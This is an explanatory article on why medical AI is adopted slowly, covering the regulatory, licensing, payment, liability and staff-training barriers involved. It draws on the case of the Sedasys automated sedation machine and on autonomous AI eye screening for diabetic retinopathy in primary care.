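# Staff retraining and regulatory resistance in the adoption of medical AI

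## Staff roles, permissions and payment in the adoption of medical AI

Medical AI is software that does part of the work of health care using methods that learn from data. Some programs look for disease in scans, some warn that a patient is getting worse, and others draft notes or prepare bills. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised roughly 1,450 devices containing AI, according to CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on competition policy by a health-care lawyer and a health-care investor. That count is a poor guide to uptake, meaning how widely and often people use a tool in care, because a hospital can buy an authorised tool and run it on only one ward, or not at all.

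The software has become very good at diagnosis, at least in tests. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system named MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI presented the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Earlier medical models typically diagnosed a patient from symptoms, laboratory results and images supplied all at once. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), describes how MAI-DxO works in steps. An "orchestrator" program simulates a panel of clinical experts. It chooses what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in the examination, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasting this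 process with the multiple-choice exams that AI already passes.

On 304 hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, used simulated cases, and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date.

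Despite gaps of that size, use of such tools in medical care is patchy. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of US physicians had used AI in some way, up from 38% a year earlier, but PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet* points out that most of that use was administrative or low-risk. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues wrote in the *Introduction* to a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on AI in health care that the sector had lagged other industries. Its use of AI has risen since then, but was still below that of most industries in 2025, according to US Census Bureau survey data.

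### Complementary change

A simulation can produce a blood result as soon as the program requests it, but in a clinic a nurse has to draw the blood, someone has to take it to the laboratory, and a clerk has to book the follow-up appointment. Most of this work is done by support staff, meaning everyone in care delivery who is not a physician, including nurses, medical assistants, radiographers, pharmacists, medical coders and clerks. A tool that changes who does what, or in what order, changes their jobs before it helps the patient. The new tasks, training, workflow and management that a technology needs to deliver its benefits are called complementary change. A hospital that buys the software without making these changes bears the expense but gets little of the benefit.

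US hospitals went through this when they replaced paper charts with electronic medical records. Earlier studies had found that hospitals with electronic records spent slightly more, although many people had expected the records to save money. In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues (2014) set out to explain why. They related the adoption of electronic records to operating costs at thousands of US hospitals between 1996 and 2009, and found the same small average increase. They then examined how the effect varied with the years since adoption and with whether the hospital was in an IT-intensive location, where it could more easily find people with computing skills.

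Costs rose at first when hospitals adopted the software. After three years, adoption had lowered costs at hospitals in IT-intensive places, but costs at other hospitals were still higher after six years. The average did not show this difference between hospitals that had adopted the same kind of software.

The likely explanation is that a hospital pays for the software and the disruption immediately, but saves money only after someone has connected the laboratory and pharmacy systems, rebuilt the order forms and taught the staff a new routine. People who can do that work are easier to hire in some places than in others. However, the evidence is observational, and IT-intensive places tend to be big cities, whose hospitals may also differ in finances or management. The study measured costs, not quality of care. Records systems affect every department, whereas many AI tools do one job, so a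 narrow tool could produce savings sooner. A loss in the first year or two therefore does not prove that an AI tool has failed, though waiting longer does not guarantee a gain.

### Six gates for one imaginary tool

Suppose a company has built software that analyses heart sounds. A medical assistant in a primary care clinic holds an electronic stethoscope to the patient's chest at check-in, and the software reports whether the patient probably has a diseased heart valve and needs an ultrasound scan. Until now, the physician has listened to the patient's heart. In the United States, the tool must meet six requirements, and different people decide whether it has met them.

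The company first needs device authorisation, a regulator's permission to market a medical device, including software, for a stated use. The FDA decides whether to grant it, to protect patients from devices that are unsafe or do not work. The stated use could be decision support, software that advises a clinician but leaves the decision to them, so a physician still has to consider each result. Or it could be autonomous AI, where the clinic acts on the result without a clinician first interpreting the sounds. The company would then need to show that the software is safe on its own when medical assistants make the recordings.

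Updates are also awkward to regulate because a learning program, unlike a hip implant, may change after sale. Under guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned changes in its first application and, if the agency approves the plan, make them later without applying again. CPI cites industry estimates of more than $500,000 in regulatory and security costs for a start-up whose product needs FDA clearance. FDA review still misses some problems. In a study of AI devices that the FDA had cleared up to November 2024, about 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, the agency's usual path for products similar to ones already on sale.

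Scope of practice is the set of tasks that law or professional rules allow an occupation to perform. In the US, state legislatures and licensing boards set it, so it can vary by state. Permitting staff to record heart sounds is probably no harder than permitting them to take blood pressure, but ordering an ultrasound scan based on the recording generally requires a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant. For many diagnostic tests, Medicare, the federal insurer for older people, also specifies how closely a physician must supervise the person performing them. Such rules protect patients from people who lack the training for a task, and they also protect the work and income of licence holders. Because one rule can do both, it is hard to judge a rule from its stated reasons alone.

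Someone also has to pay for the use of medical AI. A billing code is a numbered entry that lets a provider charge an insurer for a service. In the US it is usually a CPT code, from a list maintained by the American Medical Association, so a physicians' organisation influences this step too. A code does not guarantee payment, because Medicare and private insurers decide whether to cover the service and at what price. These decisions help them avoid spending taxes and premiums on tests of little value, and FDA authorisation does not oblige them to pay. In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, Shah (2024) identifies the disconnect between regulatory and payment decisions as a problem, along with small hospital IT budgets, and argues that present incentives favour uses of AI that are likely to raise the total cost of care.

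If the heart-sound tool has no billing code, the clinic pays for the licence and the assistant's time without reimbursement. A generous fee per recording, however, would give the clinic a reason to record everyone, including patients with almost no chance of valve disease, and insurers would also pay for the scan that follows each false alarm.

Courts decide liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, only after something has gone wrong. A company cannot apply to an agency to settle it beforehand, so malpractice insurers and hospital lawyers try to predict what courts will do. Liability gives injured patients someone to claim against and everyone else a reason to take care. If software misses a narrowed valve and the patient later collapses, ordinary negligence law still holds clinicians responsible, even if they relied on the AI in good faith, according to CPI's article. The manufacturer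 has some protection under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which requires it to warn the clinician rather than the patient. A physician who never heard the recording may well ask why they should bear the risk. Developers could face claims over poor design or a failure to warn, but a review of the literature found no single regulation that divides responsibility among the parties. In the CPI article's view, this uncertainty favours large vendors and hospital systems, which can afford the lawyers, rather than bringing the market to a halt.

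The clinic or its parent hospital also runs its own IT and governance review to protect patients, their data and the hospital's budget. Technicians have to connect the stethoscope to the patient record and keep the data secure. A committee should check that the software works on local patients, because it can be less accurate for people who differ from those in the training data. In a December 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, which works with hospital IT executives, 84% of responding organisations had an AI governance committee.

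Small providers are also less able to staff this step. According to US government figures for 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI (software that estimates a patient's risk of some event), compared with 37% of independent hospitals. This gap is consistent with the medical-records study, but large systems have more money as well as more IT staff, and the figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

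Employers, and the schools and professional bodies that decide what each occupation learns, control most staff training. Training protects patients from misuse of the tool, and staff from blame for results that nobody taught them to handle. Here the medical assistant has to learn where to place the stethoscope, when to repeat a noisy recording and what to tell a worried patient. The clerk has more scans to book, and the staff who perform them have a longer queue. Managers have little research to plan from. Miller and Mutha (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Health Workforce*, searched for US work on the subject published between January 2019 and January 2025 and selected 12 pieces. Most were conceptual or commentary, and the studies dealt largely with physicians.

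These requirements can also block one another. An insurer may want evidence from real clinics before it pays, but clinics can't produce that evidence without trained staff, and they may want payment before they train anyone.

### Rules, objections and tools that do not help

When adoption of a tool stalls, people tend to blame "regulation" for several different kinds of obstacle. Regulatory resistance is delay or limits caused by formal rules on approval, licensing, supervision or payment, including rules that a professional group lobbied for. Professional opposition is an occupation's organised objection to a tool or to a transfer of tasks, whether or not it becomes a rule. If a state medical society campaigns against letting medical assistants screen for valve disease, that is professional opposition. If the licensing board responds by requiring supervision, there is also regulatory resistance.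 Anaesthesiologists objected to Sedasys, an automated sedation machine that its maker withdrew in 2016, and nurses' unions were bargaining over AI in late 2026. An occupation may object because it stands to lose income, because its members see dangers that outsiders miss, or, quite often, for both reasons.

Uptake may also be low because a tool does not help yet. Computer-aided detection for mammograms, older software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, caused excitement when it was introduced. But it produced many false positives and had "no appreciable effect on the accuracy of radiologists", in the words of a 2019 commentary that Miller and Mutha summarise. Low uptake of a tool like that would be sensible, and changing licensing or payment rules would not make the tool better.

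A 2022 Brookings Institution report, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons why AI adoption in healthcare is lagging*, attributed slow adoption to the limits of algorithms, poor access to data, regulation and misaligned incentives. Only one of these is regulation in the usual sense. The point about algorithms is much weaker now than in 2022, at least for diagnosis. The points about data and incentives still hold, because a better model does not by itself give a hospital cleaner records or a reason to spend money.

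### What sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared it to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The 2026 essay disagrees both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit them.

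Its medical example is drug development. Clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and someone may cite this as a reason to doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the bottleneck but treat it as the start of the analysis, and ask whether drug testing could be faster and how regulators might change. The medical-records study supports their general view, since the same kind of software brought benefits in some places and not in others. But "organisational change" is broad enough to cover nearly any delay, including delay caused by a rule, so the claim is hard to refute unless somebody specifies which changes a tool needs and how long they should take.

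The competing view is that many tools already work, but incumbents and the rules around them keep those tools out. Axios' *How AI will — and won't — change health care* (2024) describes a health system "very resistant to change", in large part because of heavy regulation and the trillions of dollars at stake. It expects adoption to be slowest where AI would threaten jobs or money, and easier where it would raise revenue or productivity. If this is right, the losses to patients and payers could be large. City Journal reports a 2023 estimate that widespread adoption could save 5% to 10% of annual US health spending. This can be reconciled with Shah's warning about rising costs, because the estimate describes what AI could save, while the warning concerns how clinics currently have reason to use it.

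Physicians' early preference for administrative AI fits the Axios account and the organisational account about equally well. Software that writes notes threatens few physicians' incomes, which fits the Axios account, but it also carries less clinical risk and requires less reorganisation than diagnostic software, which fits the organisational account.

The two positions overlap. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise defending the status quo for its own sake, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. The positions differ mainly on what would happen if a rule were removed. If rules and incumbents are the main obstacle, use should rise soon afterwards. If the main obstacle is organisation, use should rise slowly, and first in places with money and skilled staff. Actual rule changes seldom separate the two explanations. A new billing code, for example, removes a barrier and also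 pays for training, so a jump in use after one would fit either view.

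## Sedasys, the automated sedation machine withdrawn in 2016

Sedasys was a machine that gave propofol, a fast-acting anaesthetic, to healthy adults during camera examinations of the bowel (colonoscopy) or of the gullet and stomach (upper endoscopy). Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, built it so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could sedate these patients without an anaesthesiologist. Its software followed fixed dosing rules, so it was simpler than later AI tools, but it took over part of a physician's job, and its maker had to deal with a regulator, a physicians' society and hospital budgets.

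US endoscopy teams already had two ways to sedate a patient. A nurse could give midazolam and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist (a nurse with advanced training in anaesthesia) could give propofol. Propofol takes effect in under a minute and wears off within about eight minutes. However, it has no antidote, and the dose that makes a patient drowsy is not far below the dose that stops their breathing.

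The drug's US label therefore reserved it for people trained in general anaesthesia who were not also carrying out the procedure. The American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the FDA to remove this warning, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) opposed the petition in 2005. The FDA rejected the petition in August 2010. According to the ASA's *FDA upholds ASA stance on safe use of propofol* (2010), the agency concluded that the drug's risks justified both the warning and the added cost of an anaesthesiologist. Ordinary endoscopy nurses lacked the training the label required, and Ethicon planned to make up for this with constant monitoring and limits on the dose.

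### How the machine gave propofol

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes a machine that monitored the patient's blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and responsiveness. It tested responsiveness by sounding a prompt and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze in reply. The test was meant to detect loss of consciousness reliably, according to *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* by Egan, an anaesthesiologist who advised Ethicon and held a small stake in a related company, Scott Labs. Staff checked responsiveness themselves if a patient could not use the handset, for example because of deafness or severe arthritis.

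The clinician chose an initial infusion rate of up to 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The machine calculated a loading dose from that rate and the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. If the patient was still uncomfortable, the clinician could raise the rate, but had to wait three minutes between increases, and the permitted increase depended on how well the patient was responding. For brief pain, the clinician could also press a top-up button, which delivered 0.25 milligrams per kilogram and then locked for 90 seconds.

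The machine also supplied oxygen and increased the flow when the patient's blood oxygen fell. At 92% saturation, a yellow alarm sounded and the machine paused the propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the reading recovered. A red alarm for very low oxygen or a pause in breathing stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. Red alarms for blood pressure or heart rate only alerted the staff, because propofol might not be the cause. Only staff could raise the dose, and they could still press the top-up button during an alarm, sometimes after a warning.

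### What the trial found

Ethicon ran its main trial at eight sites between March and October 2007. It randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The staff knew which method they were using.

| Result | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
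| Low blood oxygen during colonoscopy | 18 of 358 (5%) | 56 of 363 (15%) |
| Low blood oxygen during upper endoscopy | 17 of 138 (12%) | 24 of 141 (17%) |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Physicians' satisfaction, colonoscopy (out of 100) | 92 | 76 |
| Sedation deeper than intended, all patients | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |
| General anaesthesia, all patients | 5 | 1 |

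The primary measure combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%. Sedasys did much better in colonoscopy, with an average score of 17.8 against 98.8. Two sites had far more low oxygen than the others, but the result held when they were excluded. In upper endoscopy, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The deep sedation figures were the main problem. The numbers are small, and if the two methods were equally safe, a gap at least as large as 12 against 5 would still occur about 8% of the time. But the machine's main safety claim was that it kept patients from being sedated too deeply, so a regulator could hardly ignore a result in the wrong direction. The trial was also of little use to hospitals that already used anaesthesiologists, because none of its patients received propofol from one.

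### Refusal, appeal and approval

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 to recommend approval with conditions. The conditions were formal training for users, a study after launch, and one team member with at least a nurse's training whose only job was to monitor the machine and the patient's airway. But in February 2010 the FDA's device centre told Ethicon that it could not approve the application. The centre considered the episodes of deep sedation a "serious safety signal" and noted that no study of patient outcomes had tested Ethicon's proposed training.

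Ethicon asked for a review in March, and the FDA's notice of the appeal hearing, *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), sets out the arguments. Ethicon argued that none of the five patients who slipped into general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or run low on oxygen, and that the trial had validated the training because its investigators had received training beforehand. The device centre wanted a comparison with propofol given by anaesthesia-trained staff, as the drug's label required. Ethicon replied that its machine would replace midazolam with an opioid. That reply fitted badly with the sales pitch, since the large savings would come from replacing anaesthesiologists. Johnson & Johnson also complained that the FDA had never raised such a comparison before the refusal, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC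 Review.

The FDA formally denied approval in October 2010 and granted Ethicon's request for a review in November. The hearing was due in December 2011, but Ethicon dropped its appeal that month after the agency agreed to reconsider, as FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) reported. The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, more than five years after the application.

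### The training course and the on-site rule

The FDA attached two conditions that affected staffing. The first was training for the team member who gave the sedation. The International Society of Anaesthetic Pharmacologists developed a course for people outside anaesthesia. Its online part covered how propofol acts, which patients are at high risk, how to recognise and reverse deepening sedation, how to judge breathing from exhaled carbon dioxide, and what to do about a blocked airway. Trainees then practised rescues in five simulated scenarios. Once trained, the nurse could not help with the procedure while sedating a patient.

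FDA reviewers thought this went beyond the sedation training that gastroenterology teams typically received, but they did not know whether it could replace the hands-on experience of anaesthesia trainees. Their second condition therefore required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available, meaning on site and able to respond to an emergency. The agency expected Ethicon to write this into its contract with every facility.

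Two studies could have led to the removal of the on-site rule. One was to enrol 866 patients and record whether staff responded properly to each oxygen alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond would have kept the rule in place. If the patients had set off 200 alarms and staff had a 99.5% chance of responding to each one, the chance of at least one failure to respond would have been 63%.

The other study was to follow 7,430 patients in routine practice and count rescues, meaning cases where the gastroenterologist's team could not manage the patient's breathing and an anaesthesia professional had to step in. The FDA wanted 99% confidence that this happened to no more than 1 patient in 1,000. The study would fail after two rescues, or after one caused by deficient training.

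With 7,430 patients, the study could exclude a rescue rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence if there was one rescue, but not if there were two. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the expected number of rescues would be 7.43. The probability of seeing none would be 0.999 to the power 7,430, or about 0.06%, and the probability of seeing exactly one would be 7,430 × 0.001 × 0.999 to the power 7,429, or about 0.44%. Together these come to just under the 0.5% that a two-sided 99% confidence interval leaves at each end. The probability of seeing two or fewer would be about 2.1%, which is too high, and with two rescues the interval would extend to about 1.25 in 1,000.

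Even a machine with a true rescue rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum the FDA allowed, would have had a 17% chance of failing this test with two or more rescues.

It should have been possible to find enough patients for both post-approval studies. *The stepwise implementation of a safe and effective Endoscopist-Directed Nurse-Administered Propofol Sedation* (Godambe, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that two public hospitals on Queensland's Sunshine Coast together carry out more than 10,000 endoscopic procedures a year. But Ethicon did not launch Sedasys until October 2014, and Gizmodo reported that only four hospitals were using it by mid-2015. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as "Terminated", presumably because Johnson & Johnson withdrew the product in March 2016.

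### Where the saving went

Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 per procedure with the machine and $2,000 with an anaesthesiologist. Johnson & Johnson estimated in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) that 15 million US patients were candidates for the procedures, so the possible saving looked very large.

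The rule that anaesthesia staff be on site and able to respond at once removed much of the saving from Sedasys. A large hospital already has such staff in the building, although whoever is on call for the machine cannot be fully committed to another patient. A stand-alone endoscopy centre without them would have to pay someone to wait, and that person could simply give the propofol. The centre would save money only if one person could cover several rooms.

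A hospital that bought the machine might not have received the saving. US anaesthesiologists often bill insurers separately from the hospital, so part of the benefit would go to the insurer. The hospital would still pay for the machine, its disposable parts and a nurse who could do nothing else during the procedure.

### Did the anaesthesiologists stop it?

The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys at the 2009 panel meeting and welcomed the FDA's rejection of the device. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's concerns as a lack of safety data, limits in how the machine measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The society's members stood to lose work, but the last concern was fair. The trial did include episodes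 of lost consciousness, and Sedasys could stop the drug but could not open a blocked airway.

Not all anaesthesiologists opposed the machine. Steven Shafer, a Stanford anaesthesiologist, chaired the panel that guided its development, according to KevinMD (2013), and anaesthesia specialists designed the training course. After the FDA approved the machine, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) set up a committee to study the agency's restrictions and arranged to discuss supervision and training with Johnson & Johnson, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* (Becker's ASC Review). The society later issued guidance for anaesthesia directors whose facilities planned to use such machines.

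The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary of the failure, partly blames the society's opposition for restricting Sedasys to too few routine procedures. The FDA's records only weakly support this, because Ethicon's 2007 trial and 2008 application already covered only colonoscopy and upper endoscopy. The society probably had more effect through the propofol label, which it had defended for years and which the FDA treated as the standard Sedasys had to meet. It is impossible to tell whether the FDA would have dropped the on-site rule without that pressure, since the trial data gave the agency its own reasons to keep it.

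The machine also had problems that changing the rules would not have fixed. It was built for moderate sedation, which leaves the patient responsive. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that endoscopy frequently requires deep sedation, and that the machine might even increase costs. Doses from a Milan hospital give some idea of the difference. Mandarino, Gribaudo and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of Non-Anesthesiologist-Administered Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Endoscopy in the Healthcare System* that colonoscopy patients received about 425 milligrams of propofol on average from anaesthesiologists and about 150 from endoscopists. In the Sedasys trial the average was about 105 milligrams, though the machine's dosing assumed that patients would also receive the opioid fentanyl. A gastroenterologist used to working with an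 anaesthesiologist would probably have noticed the lighter sedation.

Dosing was also slow for a busy clinic. The loading dose took three minutes, and raising the rate could mean waiting another three. The whole procedure often lasts only about 20 minutes, and an anaesthesiologist can give more of the drug immediately. Staff in the trial used the top-up button in 77% of colonoscopies, and top-ups supplied more than a quarter of the propofol. The government summary lists the machine's inability to raise the dose by itself among the causes of its failure. This limit was a sensible safety feature, but it meant the machine still needed a nurse's full attention.

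ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* describes a smaller setback. In May 2015 Ethicon began a recall, which the FDA put in its most serious class, because disinfecting methods outside the instructions had damaged the plastic of the control unit. Staff evidently needed new cleaning habits as well as new sedation skills. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring, and had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business shortly before it dropped Sedasys, according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. The restructuring may explain the timing, but the machine had sold slowly from the start.

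The on-site rule and the moderate-sedation limit seem to explain most of the weak demand. Hospitals that used midazolam could get faster recovery and safer oxygen levels from Sedasys, but at extra expense. Those that used anaesthesiologists would get lighter sedation and still need an anaesthesiologist on site, so neither group had a strong reason to buy. Europe and Canada had approved the machine in May 2010, but business there was not enough to keep it going, so the American rule was probably not the only obstacle.

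### Trained nurses without the machine

Since then, several hospitals have shown that nurses can give propofol to low-risk patients using ordinary monitors and following a doctor's instructions. Cairns Hospital in Queensland has treated more than 40,000 patients this way, with one doctor and two nurses per procedure, according to Queensland Health's *Innovation helps 40,000 endoscopy patients in Cairns*. An earlier report on 25,000 of the hospital's procedures found sedation-related complications in 0.26%. In the United States, the main gastroenterology societies accept propofol given by trained staff who are not anaesthesia professionals, according to a 2026 review, *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*. The review also cites a series of more than 36,000 nurse-administered cases, in which fewer than 0.2% of patients had serious breathing problems, such as needing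 assisted ventilation, and none died or suffered permanent injury. These rates are not directly comparable with the FDA's limit of 1 in 1,000 for Sedasys, which counted only rescues by anaesthesia professionals.

At Canberra Hospital, nurses gave propofol in more than 33,500 procedures over nine years, but the only measure of safety was whether an emergency team attended the patient afterwards. *Attitudes of anesthetists towards an anesthesia-led nurse practitioner model for low-risk colonoscopy* criticises the Canberra study for this. Another Australian study, of 981 patients, looked more closely and found no major events during procedures, but minor heart or breathing problems in 6.4% of patients.

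The Milan study compared 4,930 procedures in which trained endoscopists managed the propofol with 539 in which anaesthesiologists did. It did not test nurses specifically. Adverse events were similarly rare in both groups, and all those in the endoscopists' group were minor. Among colonoscopy patients matched on age, weight and illness, the rates were 3.5% for endoscopists and 0.6% for anaesthesiologists. The difference was not statistically significant, but the matched groups were too small for this to be strong evidence of equal safety.

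Mandarino and colleagues also estimated that Italy could save €124.7 million over three years. They compared a scenario in which anaesthesiologists sedate every low-risk patient with one in which they sedate none, so the real saving would be smaller. Their costs imply a saving of about €44 per colonoscopy, while Engadget's figures imply roughly $1,800 for Sedasys. The gap suggests that much of the promised saving in the United States came from the high price of anaesthesia there.

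Godambe and colleagues describe how staff were trained for a new nurse programme at the two Sunshine Coast hospitals. Four nurses each completed 22 hours of workshops on drugs, airways and emergencies, with simulated cases. All staff in the programme attended a two-day assessed workshop at Cairns, then worked under gradually lighter supervision over 30 colonoscopies. The head of anaesthetics and a senior gastroenterologist had to sign them off.

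The researchers compared 118 of the resulting colonoscopies with 118 in which an anaesthetist (anaesthesiologist) gave the sedation. The nurse team's patients spent a median of 18 minutes in recovery, compared with 24 minutes for the anaesthetist group. None of the nurse team's patients had a complication, and one patient in the anaesthetist group did. But with only 118 patients, the nurse team's true complication rate could still be around 2.5%, and its patients were younger and somewhat healthier. One endoscopist performed all the nurse-sedated procedures, so differences between doctors could also have affected the results.

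Of 15 staff who answered a survey about the programme, 60% considered it safe. Some worried about rare airway emergencies and about how little the anaesthetics team had helped to design the programme. About half said they would like to take part in future, a third were unsure, and the other three did not want to. The reasons staff gave for not wanting to take part included not wanting the responsibility and not feeling comfortable without an anaesthetist in the room.

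## AI eye exams for diabetes in primary care

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It affects about a third of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. It often has no symptoms at first, so US guidelines recommend a yearly eye exam. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites an earlier finding that only 50% to 60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had a yearly exam. In smaller health systems and low-income urban areas, the rate was 30% to 40%.

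Normally, a primary care physician refers the patient to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, who widens the pupils with drops and examines the retina. This requires a second appointment and often time off work. A patient in KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge* recalled taking the bus to a specialist and then waiting a week for the result. With an AI eye exam, a clinic worker photographs the retina during an ordinary diabetes visit, and the patient gets the result before going home.

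### From photograph to result

The first of these systems was IDx-DR, which its maker, Digital Diagnostics of Iowa, now calls LumineticsCore. The patient sits in a dim room with their chin on a rest and looks into a camera. The software guides the worker through taking two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the fovea (the point of sharpest vision) and one on the optic nerve. It checks the quality of each picture and prompts the worker to retake poor ones.

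The photography takes up to about ten minutes, and the software then reports a result within 60 seconds. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina, it recommends seeing a specialist. If it detects neither, the result is negative, even if the patient has mild retinopathy, and the software recommends another test in 12 months. If the worker cannot get good enough pictures in three attempts, the software reports insufficient image quality. This is autonomous AI because no clinician looks at the photographs before the clinic acts on the result.

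Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 primary care patients with no history of retinopathy in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre, whose graders had wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The system detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Operators got usable images from 96.1% of patients.

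In April 2018, the system became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the FDA in any field of medicine. How often a positive result is right depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the system's accuracy. Nearly 24% of the trial's patients had the disease, so about three-quarters of positive results would be correct. In a clinic where 6% of patients have it, only about 37% of positive results would be correct at the same accuracy, and most referrals would be for people without the disease.

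The FDA authorised LumineticsCore for use by health care providers generally, and no eye doctor has to be present, whereas Sedasys needed an anaesthesia professional on site. The camera operators in the 2018 trial had completed a standardised training protocol. According to the chief executive of Digital Diagnostics, someone with a high school education can run the system after a few hours of training. The company, rather than the clinician, accepts contractual liability for the diagnosis, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional.

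Two competitors have since obtained FDA clearance. Eyenuk's EyeArt was cleared in 2020. A meta-analysis of 17 studies found that it had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system*. The other is AEYE-DS, from the Israeli company AEYE Health. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on its three main validation studies, which included more than 1,200 patients in total.

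### The worker's new job

Operating the camera is only part of the staff's work. The protocol for DRES-POCAI, a trial of EyeArt at two San Diego clinics for medically underserved patients, describes the whole job (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025, *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*). Staff first check that the patient is eligible. EyeArt's authorised use excludes people with diagnosed retinopathy or lasting visual impairment, people who have had injections or laser treatment in the eye, and pregnant patients.

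The operator then creates an order in the electronic record, opens it in the camera software, takes the photographs and sends them for analysis. The result goes back to the record, which generates a referral for the primary care clinician to approve. If the software finds disease, staff process a referral to a retina specialist within 24 hours. If the photographs are ungradable, staff process a referral to an ophthalmologist within 72 hours, because an underlying eye disease may have made them ungradable. Someone also has to explain the result and help the patient book the appointment.

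Operators in San Diego take a two-day course with practice sessions, competency checks and troubleshooting. But they are research assistants, so the trial will provide little evidence on whether a medical assistant can fit this work around other duties.

Danish researchers tried a much shorter course in general practices. The one-hour session consisted of two six-minute videos, a 15-page brochure and six tasks, including judging the quality of four printed photographs. *Exploring general practice staff perspectives on a teaching concept* (Krogh, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 staff, nearly all nurses, who had attended the session and then screened their own patients.

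Fifteen of the 16 staff members found the equipment easy to use. The other never understood how the programs worked together and gave up after trying to screen three patients. Four waited more than nine days for their first patient, which made the procedure harder to remember. When something went wrong, most asked a colleague before opening the brochure. One nurse felt "a bit dumb" because patients who saw an eye doctor regularly knew more about the disease than she did.

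For *Valuable insights into general practice staff's experiences and perspectives*, Krogh, Hentze and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 staff from 12 practices in the same project after about four weeks of screening. Many said the photography took only a few minutes, but the practices set aside 10 to 20 minutes per patient. Finding a dark room was a problem. Some practices covered the windows with cardboard, and one nurse swapped rooms with colleagues who were taking blood samples. Small pupils spoiled some pictures, and internet connections failed. In a practice where five people shared the work, staff struggled to build a routine.

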